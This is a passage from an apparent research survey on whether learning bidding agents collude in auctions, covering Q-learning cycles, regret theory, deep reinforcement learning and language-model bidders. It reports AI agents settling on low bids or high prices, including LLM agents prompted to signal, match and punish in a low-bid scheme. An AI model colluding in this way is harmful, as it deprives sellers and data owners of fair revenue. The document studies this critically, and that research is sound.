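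An agency that sees every client's value does not have this difficulty. In Guan, Zhang and colleagues' model, the outside bid can also stand for a reserve price, so if the agency represents every buyer in the market, the owner receives only the reserve price.

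## Low bids among separate learners in first-price auctions

Agents can also settle on low bids when each one trains only on its own profit. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) gives the clearest example, from first-price auctions. Two Q-learning agents bid repeatedly for an item worth exactly 1 to both. The winner's reward was 1 minus the price, and the loser's was zero. The agents chose from 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, so even the highest bid left a small profit. Each agent kept one estimate per bid and no record of earlier auctions.

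Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions, where the agents ended up bidding 0.95, and 0.24 in first-price auctions. The final first-price bids varied widely across simulations, but the two agents in each simulation ended up with the same bid.

Competition should produce high bids under both rules. If the rival bids 0.30 in a first-price auction, an agent does best to bid 0.35, and the two should keep outbidding each other until they reach the top of the range. The threat of punishment, economists' usual explanation for a failure to compete, doesn't fit these results. Suppose two patient players share the lowest bid and return to competition for good if either deviates. With these 19 bids, the scheme holds if the discount factor is at least 0.49 in a first-price auction and 0.51 in a second-price auction. If the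 players take turns winning instead, the thresholds are 0.63 and 0.03 respectively, so collusion should be easier in second-price auctions. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, high enough for all of these schemes, yet they bid low only in first-price auctions. They also had no memory, so they couldn't recognise a deviation.

### How the bids fall back

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the low bids to a cycle. The table shows one turn of it, starting with both agents at 0.30.

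| Bids (A, B) | Average profit per auction (A, B) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35 | A tries 0.35 and wins every time |
| 0.35, 0.30 | 0.65, 0 | B tries other bids until it matches A |
| 0.35, 0.35 | 0.325, 0.325 | Both earn less than they did at 0.30 and drift back |

While both agents bid $b$, each wins half the time, and its estimate for that bid settles near

$$Q(b) = \frac{1-b}{2(1-\gamma)} .$$

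With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 35 at a bid of 0.30. When A tries 0.35, it nearly doubles its profit, so it switches. B now loses every auction, its estimate for 0.30 falls, and it starts trying other bids. Lower bids lose too. If B bids above 0.35, it wins, but then A loses and starts trying other bids. If B matches A at 0.35, they tie again, and their estimates for 0.35 fall towards 32.5.

A's estimate for 0.30 is still close to 35, because A has hardly updated it since switching to 0.35. That estimate dates from when B was also bidding 0.30, but A cannot detect this, so it goes back to 0.30. An agent that goes back alone loses, but sooner or later both happen to try a lower bid at about the same time, profit from it and stay there for a while. That bid may be 0.30 or another low bid.

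A high discount factor gives the agents more time to arrive at the same bid. With such a factor and the learning rate Banchio and Skrzypacz used, 0.05, a single loss lowers an agent's estimate for its preferred bid by only 0.05%. An agent that returned to 0.30 alone would need about 150 straight losses before its estimate for 0.35 was higher again. With a discount factor of 0.25, it would need two.

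The bids therefore keep changing as long as the agents explore. In one simulation of 100 million auctions, agents that explored 0.1% of the time throughout spent most of the first-price auctions moving among several pairs of low bids. In the main experiment, exploration fades out, so each pair of agents probably stays at whatever bids it has reached by then, which would explain why the final bids vary widely.

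The bids also don't fall all the way to 0.05, although that would be best for the agents. Early on, the rival bids roughly at random and a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so agents abandon it before they can coordinate on it. Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this by adding useless bids between −0.3 and 0. A bid of 0.05 then beat a random rival almost 30% of the time, and the agents settled on the lowest profitable bids more often.

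In a second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid. If B bids 0.30, A pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.80, so it has no reason to prefer 0.35. If A settles on 0.80, B has to bid at least that much to win. The bids climb until both agents reach 0.95. If B then tries a lower bid, A's price falls automatically, so A keeps bidding 0.95. In a first-price auction, A would gain by lowering its bid to one step above B's, which allows the pair to move away from high bids.

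### Other explanations

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran further simulations to see which difference between first-price and second-price auctions mattered. A second-price auction has a dominant strategy, meaning that one bid is at least as good as any other whatever the rival does, and such a bid may be easier to learn. To test this, they mixed the two payment rules, so that the winner paid a weighted average of both bids. Competition persisted when the weight on the winner's own bid was small and declined gradually as that weight increased. Any weight on the winner's own bid removes the dominant strategy, so if dominance were the explanation, competition should have collapsed as soon as the weight rose above zero.

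Another possibility is that agents in first-price auctions overlook the profitable bids because there are fewer of them. From a shared bid of 0.35, all 12 higher bids raise an agent's immediate profit in a second-price auction, but only the six from 0.40 to 0.65 do so in a first-price auction. When Banchio and Skrzypacz restricted exploration to the bids directly above and below the current one, which gives the agents one good option and one bad option under either rule, the results barely changed.

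Agents that started with bids of 0.40 each, and explored enough to move away from them, returned to competitive bids in second-price auctions but kept bidding low in first-price auctions. This suggests that low bids are less stable in second-price auctions, rather than equally stable but harder to reach.

The final test added a downward pull by making the agents sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimate was close to the best. Bids then fell below the competitive level in second-price auctions too. This is weaker evidence than the other tests, because agents built to favor low bids could be expected to bid low under any rule. But the result is consistent with the cycle, and the other three explanations had failed.

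Adding bidders only partly prevented low bids. With three agents, low bids were harder to sustain, but they returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz raised the discount factor to 0.999. The two researchers also added an outside bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1. The two agents would have done best to bid 0.50 each, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65.

### Telling bidders what it took to win

In the main experiment, each agent was told only whether it had won. Banchio and Skrzypacz then ran first-price auctions in which each agent also saw its rival's bid afterward. The agent used this to calculate what every other bid would have earned and to update its payoff estimates for all 19 possible bids at once. In 500 simulations, bids rose to about 0.90. This is an equilibrium for two bidders on this grid, because raising a bid to 0.95 would double an agent's chance of winning but halve its profit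 from each win.

The extra information breaks the cycle by stopping the agents from drifting back to the lower bid. When both bid 0.35, each can now calculate that 0.30 would have lost, so it lowers its outdated estimate for 0.30 and no longer has a reason to return to that bid. When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it began giving buyers this kind of information by reporting the minimum bid that would have won.

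Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, found that hiding rivals' bids raised revenue by 22%. They simulated a generalised second-price auction with two advertising slots, which brought five and two clicks, and three advertisers that valued a click at 3, 2 and 1. Agents that saw every bid could update all their estimates, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, but they also remembered the previous round's bids and could base their next bid on them. Agents that saw only their own reward could do neither.

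| Auction | What the agents could do | Revenue | Competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Update only the bid they made | 0.24 | 0.90–0.95 |
| First-price | Update every bid | About 0.90 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Generalised second-price | Update only the bid they made | 8.76 | 10 |
| Generalised second-price | The same, and remember the last price they paid | 7.79 | 10 |
| Generalised second-price | Update every bid and remember all bids | 7.20 | 10 |
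| Generalised second-price | The same, but ignore future rewards | 8.57 | 10 |

Nearly all of the difference between 8.76 and 7.20 comes from the middle advertiser, whose bid sets the price of the top slot. It bid 1.51 on average when bids were hidden and 1.20 when they were visible. The weakest advertiser wins nothing as long as it bids below the middle one, so its bids vary across that whole range, and they set the price the middle advertiser pays. The middle advertiser therefore has a reason to keep the range narrow, which it does by bidding 1.20, just above what a click is worth to the weakest advertiser. When Decarolis and colleagues forced the middle advertiser's bid up to 1.60 for one round, the weakest advertiser raised its bid as well, and within a few rounds all the bids had returned to their earlier levels.

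An agent can learn this only if it connects its bid today with its price tomorrow, which requires both memory and some weight on future rewards. Decarolis and colleagues removed each in turn while still letting the agents update their estimates for every bid. In both cases, revenue returned to near its level with hidden bids, so the combination of memory and weight on future rewards made disclosure costly to the seller. Updating the estimates for every bid had little effect by itself in their auction, probably because a bidder there can't lower its price by bidding less for the same slot, so the outdated estimates that cause problems in a first-price auction hardly matter.

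The two findings are compatible because disclosure raised revenue when agents without memory bid in first-price auctions, and lowered it when agents with memory bid in generalised second-price auctions. A data marketplace that runs first-price auctions could face a case that neither experiment covers, in which agents both update every bid and remember what rivals did. Banchio and Skrzypacz warned that buyers might respond to disclosure by switching to agents with memory.

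### Agents with memory in procurement auctions

*AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026) gives some evidence of how memory can affect bids under a first-price rule. Its simulated government buys from firms in reverse auctions, so the danger is a price that is too high. Two Q-learning agents with no costs chose bids from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Each saw both bids from the previous round but updated only its estimate for the bid it had made. Over 100 simulations of 100,000 auctions each, the average bid ended at about 0.6. This is well above both the competitive bid of 1/6 and a bid of 2/6 each, which is also an equilibrium with two firms and steps this coarse. With three firms, the average fell to 2/6.

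Tai suggests that punishment keeps the price up. In one simulation, an agent that had bid 2/3 and been undercut at 1/2 would respond by bidding 1/6. This mechanism differs from the cycle, which works without memory. But Tai found this response by inspecting the learned policy and didn't test whether it made undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found pricing agents that seemed to retaliate in a similar way, but the retaliation wasn't the reason prices stayed high. Tai's agents may also have had too little practice. Each had to learn 343 estimates, one for each of seven bids in each of 49 situations, and made roughly 20,000 random bids, an average of fewer than 60 per estimate.

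*Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) reports a more reassuring result from a model of public procurement in which learning agents bid and the lowest price wins. In the model, this rule was generally resistant to tacit coordination that nobody had engineered.

### Does the result replicate?

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's low bids and then varied the agents' settings. The original agents start with "optimistic" estimates, higher than any reward they could collect, so each bid at first earns less than estimated and the agents try them all. Of two pairs of agents with the same constant rate of exploration, the pair with optimistic estimates kept returning to low bids, while the pair whose estimates started at zero reached the competitive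 level. Bids also rose when the discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.99, when the two agents had different settings, and when one of them used another learning method.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, revised March 2026) found no general revenue loss from first-price auctions. Rawat varied ten features of the auction and the agents across 1,024 simulations, with every item again worth 1 to every bidder. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% of the average, far more than any change of payment rule did.

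An average over so many settings could hide a large revenue gap in some of them. Rawat's coefficients can be used to estimate the gap under conditions close to those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, with two bidders, a high discount factor and agents that update only the bid they made. Estimated first-price revenue is about 0.02 below second-price revenue, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a gap of 0.71.

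The amount of exploration may explain much of this. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents made only about 125 random bids each in a million auctions and otherwise relied on their optimistic starting estimates. Rawat's agents began by bidding entirely at random and stopped making random bids only near the end. On one of the schedules, that comes to some 45,000 random bids in 100,000 auctions. That much exploration would wipe out the effect of any starting estimate, and the starting estimates indeed made almost no difference to Rawat's revenue. Rawat also let agents bid the full value of 1. Against a rival that bids 1, every bid earns nothing, so an agent has no reason to stay at the top of the range. Banchio and Skrzypacz had capped bids at 0.95 to avoid this, and the cap may partly explain why their second-price auctions looked so competitive.

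Rawat's results on disclosure are the opposite of what the earlier studies would suggest. Agents that updated every bid brought in about 9% less revenue than agents that updated only their own, and revenue was also lower within first-price auctions, though by a smaller amount. Agents that remembered the last winning bid brought in about 4% more than agents that did not. These effects are averages over many other settings, so they don't refute either earlier experiment, but a marketplace could not count on publishing the winning bid to raise prices.

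### When values differ and money runs out

Two buyers rarely value an owner's data equally, and one buyer values different owners' data differently. Banchio and Skrzypacz list the effects of both differences as open questions. The cycle depends on the agents reaching equal bids and splitting the wins, which seems less likely if one values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5, or if the values change with every auction.

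Rawat tested Q-learning agents whose values depended on signals redrawn for each auction. First-price revenue was 11% below second-price revenue on average. The coefficients suggest that the shortfall came almost entirely from auctions with four bidders, where first-price auctions brought in about 0.46 and second-price auctions 0.57, although Rawat's discussion states the reverse. If the signals were evenly spread between 0 and 1, competitive bidding would have yielded about 0.55 with four bidders and a third with two. With two bidders, both rules brought in roughly 0.40. Some first-price bids were therefore too low, but not nearly as low as when values were constant, and not in the two-bidder auctions, where the original result would lead one to expect low bids. Bichler and colleagues also redrew values in every auction, and their three agents, which used a different learning method, learned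 to bid at the competitive level.

First-price revenue can fall short even then, depending on what the agents maximize. Many advertising agents maximize return on investment, the profit per dollar spent, which gives them more reason to bid low. Bichler and colleagues calculated the equilibrium bids for two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05. A bidder that values the item at 1 bids 0.50 if it maximizes profit and 0.25 if it maximizes return on investment. In a second-price auction, it would bid 1 in either case.

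Budgets change the comparison again. Rawat also simulated agents that multiply every value by a common factor, and adjust that factor to keep spending on schedule, instead of learning the worth of each bid. With these agents, first-price auctions brought in 9% or 29% more than second-price auctions, depending on how the agents adjusted the factor. The size of the budgets mattered much more than the payment rule. Rawat warns that low bids caused by tight budgets can look just like collusion in the data but call for the opposite remedy.

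Whether the cycle could arise among data buyers depends first on what their agents are trained to maximize. An agent that learned by trial and error to maximize Fed-Bidder's objective, value minus bid, would have the same incentive to lower its bids. The agents in MAAB and MARL-AFL, whose reward ignores the price, would benefit from a return to lower bids only by having more money left for later auctions.

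The agents would also need a lot of practice. Revenue took more than 55,000 auctions to settle in half of Rawat's simulations with constant values, and more than 89,000 in half of those with varying values. Few data owners will ever hold that many auctions, so agents that learned to bid low would most likely have done so in simulated markets before placing a real bid.

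## Which kinds of learning agent end up bidding low

The low bids in first-price auctions came from agents using Q-learning, and changing its settings could make them disappear. Data buyers could use many other learning methods. Recent theory identifies a large group of algorithms that cannot sustain certain low-bid patterns, but this guarantee depends on the payment rule and even on which bids are allowed. There is little such theory for deep reinforcement learning and language models, so the evidence on them comes from experiments.

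### Two kinds of regret

Theorists often classify learning algorithms by regret, the reward an agent missed by not acting differently. Write $b^t$ for the bid an agent made in auction $t$, and $r^t(b)$ for the reward that bid $b$ would have earned there, given what the rivals bid. External regret compares the agent's total reward with that of the best single bid, repeated every time:

$$R_{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_{b'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[r^t(b') - r^t(b^t)\right].$$

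Internal regret is a finer measure. It picks out the auctions in which the agent made one particular bid $b$, and compares its reward there with what some replacement $b'$ would have earned:

$$R_{\text{int}}(T) = \max_{b,\,b'} \sum_{t\,:\,b^t=b} \left[r^t(b') - r^t(b)\right].$$

An algorithm minimizes either kind of regret if the regret per auction shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the rivals do.

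Learning agents that minimize external regret can still collude. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of the market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning. Two sellers usually charge the same high price and occasionally, at the same moment, a far higher one. If the competitive price is 2, for example, they could charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 990 in the rest. A seller that always charged slightly less than 10 would earn more in most rounds but lose the large profit from the rounds at 990. A seller that always charged slightly less than 990 would sell almost nothing in the rounds at 10. No fixed price does better than the pattern, so neither seller has any external regret.

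The same thing can happen to a data owner in a first-price auction. Suppose the item is worth 1 to both bidders, any bid from zero up is allowed, and the two always bid the same amount as each other. They vary that amount so that it is at most $x$ with probability

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{e\,(1-x)}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1-\tfrac{1}{e}.$$

They then bid zero in 37% of auctions and never more than 0.63. The average price is 0.26, and each bidder earns 0.37 per auction. A bidder that switched to a fixed bid just above $x$ would win a fraction $F(x)$ of the auctions at a profit of about $1-x$ each. For every $x$ in the range, this averages $1/e$, or about 0.37, per auction, which is what the bidder already earns. Its external regret is therefore zero, although the owner receives only about a quarter of what the item is worth.

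The pattern shows up as internal regret, because in the auctions where both bid zero, a bidder could have raised its profit from 0.5 to nearly 1 by bidding slightly more.

Low external regret permits these outcomes, but common algorithms may never reach them. Nisan and Zerah simulated two such algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' original market. Multiplicative weights picks each action with probability proportional to a weight that grows with the action's past rewards. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each action's total past reward and picks the action with the highest result. Over a million rounds, both settled at the competitive price.

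### Agents that give up dominated bids

Both of these algorithms are mean-based, which means that they stop choosing an action once its average reward falls clearly behind. Let $\sigma^t(b)$ be the total that bid $b$ would have earned in the first $t$ auctions. A mean-based agent has some function $\gamma(t)$ that shrinks to zero, such that

$$\sigma^t(b') - \sigma^t(b) > \gamma(t)\,t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(b^t = b) \le \gamma(t).$$

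Earlier work had shown that mean-based agents compete in several markets. But multiplicative weights is no longer mean-based if its learning rate shrinks over time, as it usually does in practice, and no algorithm that minimizes internal regret is mean-based.

Nisan and Zerah therefore require less. They call a bid $b$ empirically dominated if some other bid $b'$ would have earned more in almost every auction so far, that is, if

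$$\left|\{s \le t : r^s(b) \ge r^s(b')\}\right| \le \delta t$$

for a small $\delta$. A domination-avoiding agent learns to make such bids almost never. The class contains all mean-based algorithms, multiplicative weights with a shrinking learning rate, and every algorithm that minimizes internal regret.

Their main theorem is that when domination-avoiding agents repeatedly play the same finite game, in the long run they almost never use an action that iterated elimination removes. Iterated elimination deletes every action that earns strictly less than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeats this on the remaining game until there is nothing more to delete. In Calvano and colleagues' market, this procedure deletes every price more than two grid steps from the competitive one, so two domination-avoiding sellers cannot collude. The theorem requires every agent in the market to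 be domination-avoiding, so a marketplace could not rely on it if one buyer used another kind of agent.

Q-learning is not domination-avoiding, which Nisan and Zerah attribute to the way it takes future rewards into account. A Q-learning pricing agent that remembers the last prices can learn that cutting its price now will reduce its later earnings, and so forgo the immediate gain. A domination-avoiding agent has to drop a price that has nearly always earned less than another would have earned in the same round, even if the dropped price leads to higher earnings later. An agent can have memory and still be domination-avoiding, for example if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each situation it remembers.

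This explanation does not fit the Q-learning agents that Banchio and Skrzypacz tested in first-price auctions. Those agents had no memory, so no bid could lead to a better or worse situation, and outdated estimates kept their bids low. Q-learning can therefore fail the test without any foresight. Limited feedback alone does not explain the failure either. The algorithm EXP3 also receives only the reward for the bid it made, yet it is mean-based because it corrects for how rarely it tries each bid.

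### The theorem applied to auctions

Nisan and Zerah apply their theorem to price competition between sellers, but it covers any finite game, including a small auction. For example, two bidders might each value the item at 1 and choose from four permitted bids, with a coin toss to settle ties. The table gives a bidder's average profit for each pair of bids.

| Own bid | Rival bids 0.2 | Rival bids 0.4 | Rival bids 0.6 | Rival bids 0.8 |
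|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price** | | | | |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Second-price** | | | | |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the second-price auction, a bid of 0.8 earns more than 0.2 in every column, which rules out 0.2. Once neither bidder uses 0.2, the first column no longer applies, and 0.8 earns more than 0.4 in all the others, which rules out 0.4. The same reasoning then rules out 0.6, so domination-avoiding agents must end up bidding 0.8.

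Elimination removes no bids in the first-price auction. Only 0.8 earns anything against a rival bidding 0.8, so no other bid can dominate the lower ones. Bidding 0.8 doesn't dominate them either, because it earns less than they do against a rival bidding 0.2. The same reasoning holds for the 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95 that Banchio and Skrzypacz used. Elimination keeps all 19 under the first-price rule and only 0.95 under the second-price rule.

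However, a lemma in Nisan and Zerah's proof constrains first-price bids. An agent can keep using a bid only if no alternative is strictly better against every bid its rival keeps using. Two agents therefore cannot both stay at 0.30, because 0.35 does better against 0.30. With bids in steps of 0.05, the lowest bid at which both can stay is 0.90.

The lemma also rules out a cycle confined to low bids. Suppose 0.30 is the lowest bid that either agent keeps using. It earns something only when the rival also bids 0.30, and then it earns 0.35 on average. If the rival's highest regular bid were 0.60, an agent that matched it would earn 0.40 against a bid of 0.30 and a positive amount against every other bid, so it would always do better than by bidding 0.30. An agent can keep using 0.30 only if the rival also keeps returning to bids of 0.65 or more. In general, if the lowest bid in use is some $a$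 below 0.90, the agents must also keep using bids of at least $(1+a)/2$. This rules out the drift among low bids seen with Q-learning, but it doesn't determine how often the higher bids must occur, or therefore how much the owner earns on average.

The guarantee for second-price auctions depends on capping bids below the full value of 1. If agents may also bid 1, every bid earns nothing against a rival who bids 1, so no bid is strictly better than another in that case and elimination removes nothing. One agent could then always bid 1 while the other always bids 0.05, and the owner would sell for 0.05. The high bidder has the best possible outcome and the low bidder could not profit from any other bid, so neither ever uses a dominated bid. When bids stop at 0.95, the low bidder could gain a little by also bidding 0.95, and only that small gain prevents the same outcome. The extra bid matters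 less in a first-price auction, since agents still cannot settle together on one low bid.

The theorem also assumes a fixed game without budgets, and it takes the agents' rewards as given. If two agents each train on their combined winnings and the item is worth 1 to both, every pair of bids earns them the same reward. No bid is dominated, so a domination-avoiding agent can bid as low as any other agent.

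### Deep reinforcement learning

MAAB and MARL-AFL use neural networks instead of Q-tables, so experiments with deep reinforcement learning resemble them more closely than table-based experiments do. The results of these experiments are mixed, with the least collusion in Sadoune and colleagues' model of public tenders. Each bidder in the model chooses between a fair price and a higher, collusive one. The lowest price wins, so the high price is profitable only if everyone asks it, and any one bidder gains by switching to the fair price. With equal bidders, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

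Sadoune and colleagues compared deep Q-learning and MAPPO with three simpler algorithms that ignore the state of the market. MAPPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps. The table shows how two equal bidders behaved, averaged over training. Its last column gives the share of auctions in which both would have asked the high price if each had asked it as often as it did, but independently of the other.

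| Algorithm | Both ask fair price | Both ask high price | Both high by coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 40% | 58% | 35% |
| Deep Q-learning | 37% | 16% | 16% |
| MAPPO | 52% | 10% | 8% |
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 3% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 70% | 3% | 3% |

The deep Q-learning agents asked the high price fairly often but did not coordinate on it. The epsilon-greedy agents explored at random 30% of the time, which alone accounts for nearly all their high prices.

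Only the upper-confidence-bound agents clearly coordinated. Each picks the action with the highest plausible payoff given its record so far and never acts at random, so two agents with the same record make the same choice. With five equal bidders, they all asked the high price in 43% of auctions, compared with at most 2% for the other algorithms. When the five differed in market power, the upper-confidence-bound figure fell to 8%. The game had only two prices, so it cannot show whether agents would drift through intermediate bids, as the Q-learning agents did.

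High prices were far more common in an online-shop simulation in *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024). Three or five sellers set prices using either a deep Q-network or PPO, the single-agent method on which MAPPO builds. Goods cost 1 to supply, the competitive benchmark price was 1.01 and the monopoly price was 1.50. Prices ended above the benchmark in all 90 runs, each of which had 10,000 episodes of 365 price decisions. Hiding rivals' prices from the agents in 30 of the runs hardly changed the result.

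Schlechtinger and colleagues count any price above 1.01 as collusive, but that benchmark fits only one of their three demand settings, the one in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. In another, a seller's share of customers is proportional to how far its price lies below 2. If three sellers charge 1.01 and one raises its price to 1.50, its share falls from a third to a fifth, but its margin grows from 0.01 to 0.50. Its profit is then 30 times as high, without any cooperation from the others. In the remaining setting, an even mixture of the other two, its profit would be about 15 times as high. Even competing sellers can therefore be expected to charge more than 1.01 in both of these settings. Prices also ended above 1.01 when every customer bought from the cheapest seller, which is better evidence of collusion, but they varied more and the agents earned less.

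In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) separate collusion from other sources of high prices. They trained four power generators to bid in a seven-node power network for 100,000 rounds. The generators used TD3, in which one neural network chooses the bid and a second estimates how well it will pay. The second could use information about the whole market during training, so the generators were not fully independent learners. Across 18 settings, the researchers varied demand, the generators' costs and whether power lines had limits. Prices were only modestly above cost without line limits, but the markup was much larger with them.

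Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then tested three of the settings with line limits for collusion. In one test, they forced a generator to pursue its immediate profit. In both low-demand settings, rivals bid more aggressively for a while, which cut the deviating generator's profit, and then returned to their earlier bids. In the third setting, with medium demand, rivals did not respond this way, and the deviating generator kept its gain. They attribute the high prices in that setting to line limits that shield generators from competition.

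Even the two suspicious cases are ambiguous. When the agents were retrained with almost no memory and little weight on future profit, the punishment vanished but the bids did not generally fall. Punishment is therefore very unlikely to have been the main reason prices stayed up, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much the same for Q-learning sellers. A data buyer could have similar market power without colluding, for instance if it is the only bidder able to use an owner's records.

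### Language models as bidders

Language models don't need as much practice as Q-learning agents because they start with general knowledge and can follow instructions from the first auction.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 in much the same first-price auction as Banchio and Skrzypacz used. Two agents bid 300 times for an item worth the same to both. Before each bid, an agent received up to 100 past results, including the bid it would have needed to win, and its own notes from the previous round. All agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit and to explore different strategies. In half the runs, the instructions also included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and in the other half, a reminder that higher bids win more often.

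The average agent earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction with the reminder about payments and 0.6% with the reminder about winning. The two agents' profits and the seller's revenue add up to the value, so the seller received about 77% of it with the payment reminder and 99% with the other. In equilibrium, agents bid the full value or a cent or so less. With the payment reminder, bids were well below that, but far above the Q-learning agents' bids, which brought the seller 24% of the value. The agents bid this low even though they learned the minimum winning bid, the kind of feedback that had made Q-learning agents compete.

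The auction test has only 12 runs per prompt, all from March 2024, on a model several generations old. Fish and colleagues did repeat their main experiment, on sellers' prices, with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, so the tendency to price high persisted after two years of model development.

The pricing experiments also suggest that concern about price wars may be part of the cause. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Telling agents to prefer early profit to later profit should weaken this concern, but it barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. Agents given the instruction even mentioned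 price wars more often in their notes.

In an experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Gemini Pro lowered their bids together. They bid for shares of a resource, and each received a share proportional to its bid and paid what it had bid. With two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2, the equilibrium bid was 0.5 each. In one run, the bids soon fell to 0.1 and 0.2, so the agents paid 0.3 in total, compared with 1.0 at equilibrium.

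The agents had been prompted to do this. Their prompt included an explanation that if all agents lower their bids by the same factor, they receive the same shares for less money. The stated goal was "Establish a low-bid cooperation state to save money", and the suggested strategy was to signal with an unusually low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The experiment shows that language models can carry out a low-bid scheme within ten rounds through their bids alone, but it is not evidence that they would arrive at one unprompted.

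Yao and colleagues also tried plainer instructions. Agents told to maximize profit in the current round reached the competitive equilibrium. Agents told only to maximize profit over all rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Even with help from the prompt, groups of more than two agents failed to cooperate fully when they saw only the sum of all bids.

A buyer could thus cause low bids, intentionally or not, with a sentence in a prompt. Someone who inspected Yao and colleagues' prompt would see that it invites collusion. But the reminder in Fish and colleagues' auction, that lower bids lead to lower payments, is a true statement that any buyer might include.

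### Collusion or unfinished learning

Some researchers doubt that results like these should be called collusion. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied bandit algorithms playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These algorithms keep an average reward for each action and ignore rivals. They often cooperated because they tended to make the same choice at the same time.

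This can mislead them, for example, in a first-price auction with two possible bids, 0.30 and 0.35. If both agents always bid alike, each earns an average of 0.35 at the lower bid and 0.325 at the higher, so the lower bid looks better. Neither agent ever sees that it could earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35 against the other's 0.30. If they chose independently, the higher bid would always look better. The lower bid looks better only if the rival matches an agent's bid more than 96% of the time.

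Whether agents keep bidding low depends on how they explore. Douglas and colleagues proved that two agents that never stop making random choices do not collude in the long run. Agents whose randomness fades sometimes do, and two identical agents without randomness always do. This fits the tender experiment, in which only the upper-confidence-bound agents coordinated. But the first result applies to agents that average all their past results. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning agents, which give recent results more weight, kept bidding low even when they never stopped exploring.

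*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) makes a related argument about sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales data and ignore their rivals' prices. If the sellers explore too little, their prices settle at a level that depends on chance. In three simulations of 10,000 rounds with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and a third in between. When sellers kept exploring enough, prices converged to the competitive level. On this view, many reported high prices come from sellers that stopped experimenting before they had learned enough about their market.

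The two papers differ on whether firms would correct the problem themselves. Douglas and colleagues point out that choosing at random forever costs a firm money, so it has a reason to use the algorithms that can end in collusion. Wu and Zeevi find that a seller that varies its prices more than the others learns its market better and earns more, which gives every seller a reason to explore. A seller that also includes rivals' prices in its model does better still. Data buyers would find it hard to include rivals' bids in their models when auctions reveal only the winner and the price.

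Fish and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining algorithmic collusion by its result, as Bichler and colleagues do. This definition suits data owners, who lose the same amount whether the bidders punish each other, happen to change their bids together, or stopped exploring too soon. A proof that bids recover in the long run is little help to an owner that will hold only a few hundred auctions.

The critics' argument does not apply to agents that train on a fully shared reward, because such agents can learn their market perfectly and still bid low. More exploration would only confirm that higher bids would not increase their reward.

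## Agents that learn a minimum bid

Wen and colleagues' main protection against low bids was to pair each bidding agent with a bar agent, which exists only during training and proposes a minimum bid for it, called a bar, in every auction. If the bidding agent bids less than its bar, both agents get a reward of zero for that auction. Tang and Yu later used the same design for data auctions. Revenue in Wen and colleagues' simulations was higher with bars than without. But the bar agents' reward gives them no reason to set high bars, so the published explanation of how the design works can't be entirely right.

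### Why every bidder gets its own bar

The simplest version of the idea sets one fixed threshold for every agent. An agent that bids at least that much receives its usual share of the reward, and an agent that bids less receives nothing. The threshold affects only the training reward, so a bid below it still enters the auction and can win. Wen and colleagues rejected this version as a general solution because the threshold needs careful tuning. If it is too high, it hurts advertisers, and if it is too low, it hardly raises revenue.

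They next considered a single bar agent that acts for the platform and sets a new bar for each item, using the current values and budgets. They expected that an agent rewarded only with the payment would set extremely high bars, which would reduce welfare. They also saw that one bar can't suit all the bidders for an item, because they value it differently and have different budgets left. In a data auction, a bar that a start-up could meet might have no effect on a large drug company bidding for the same records.

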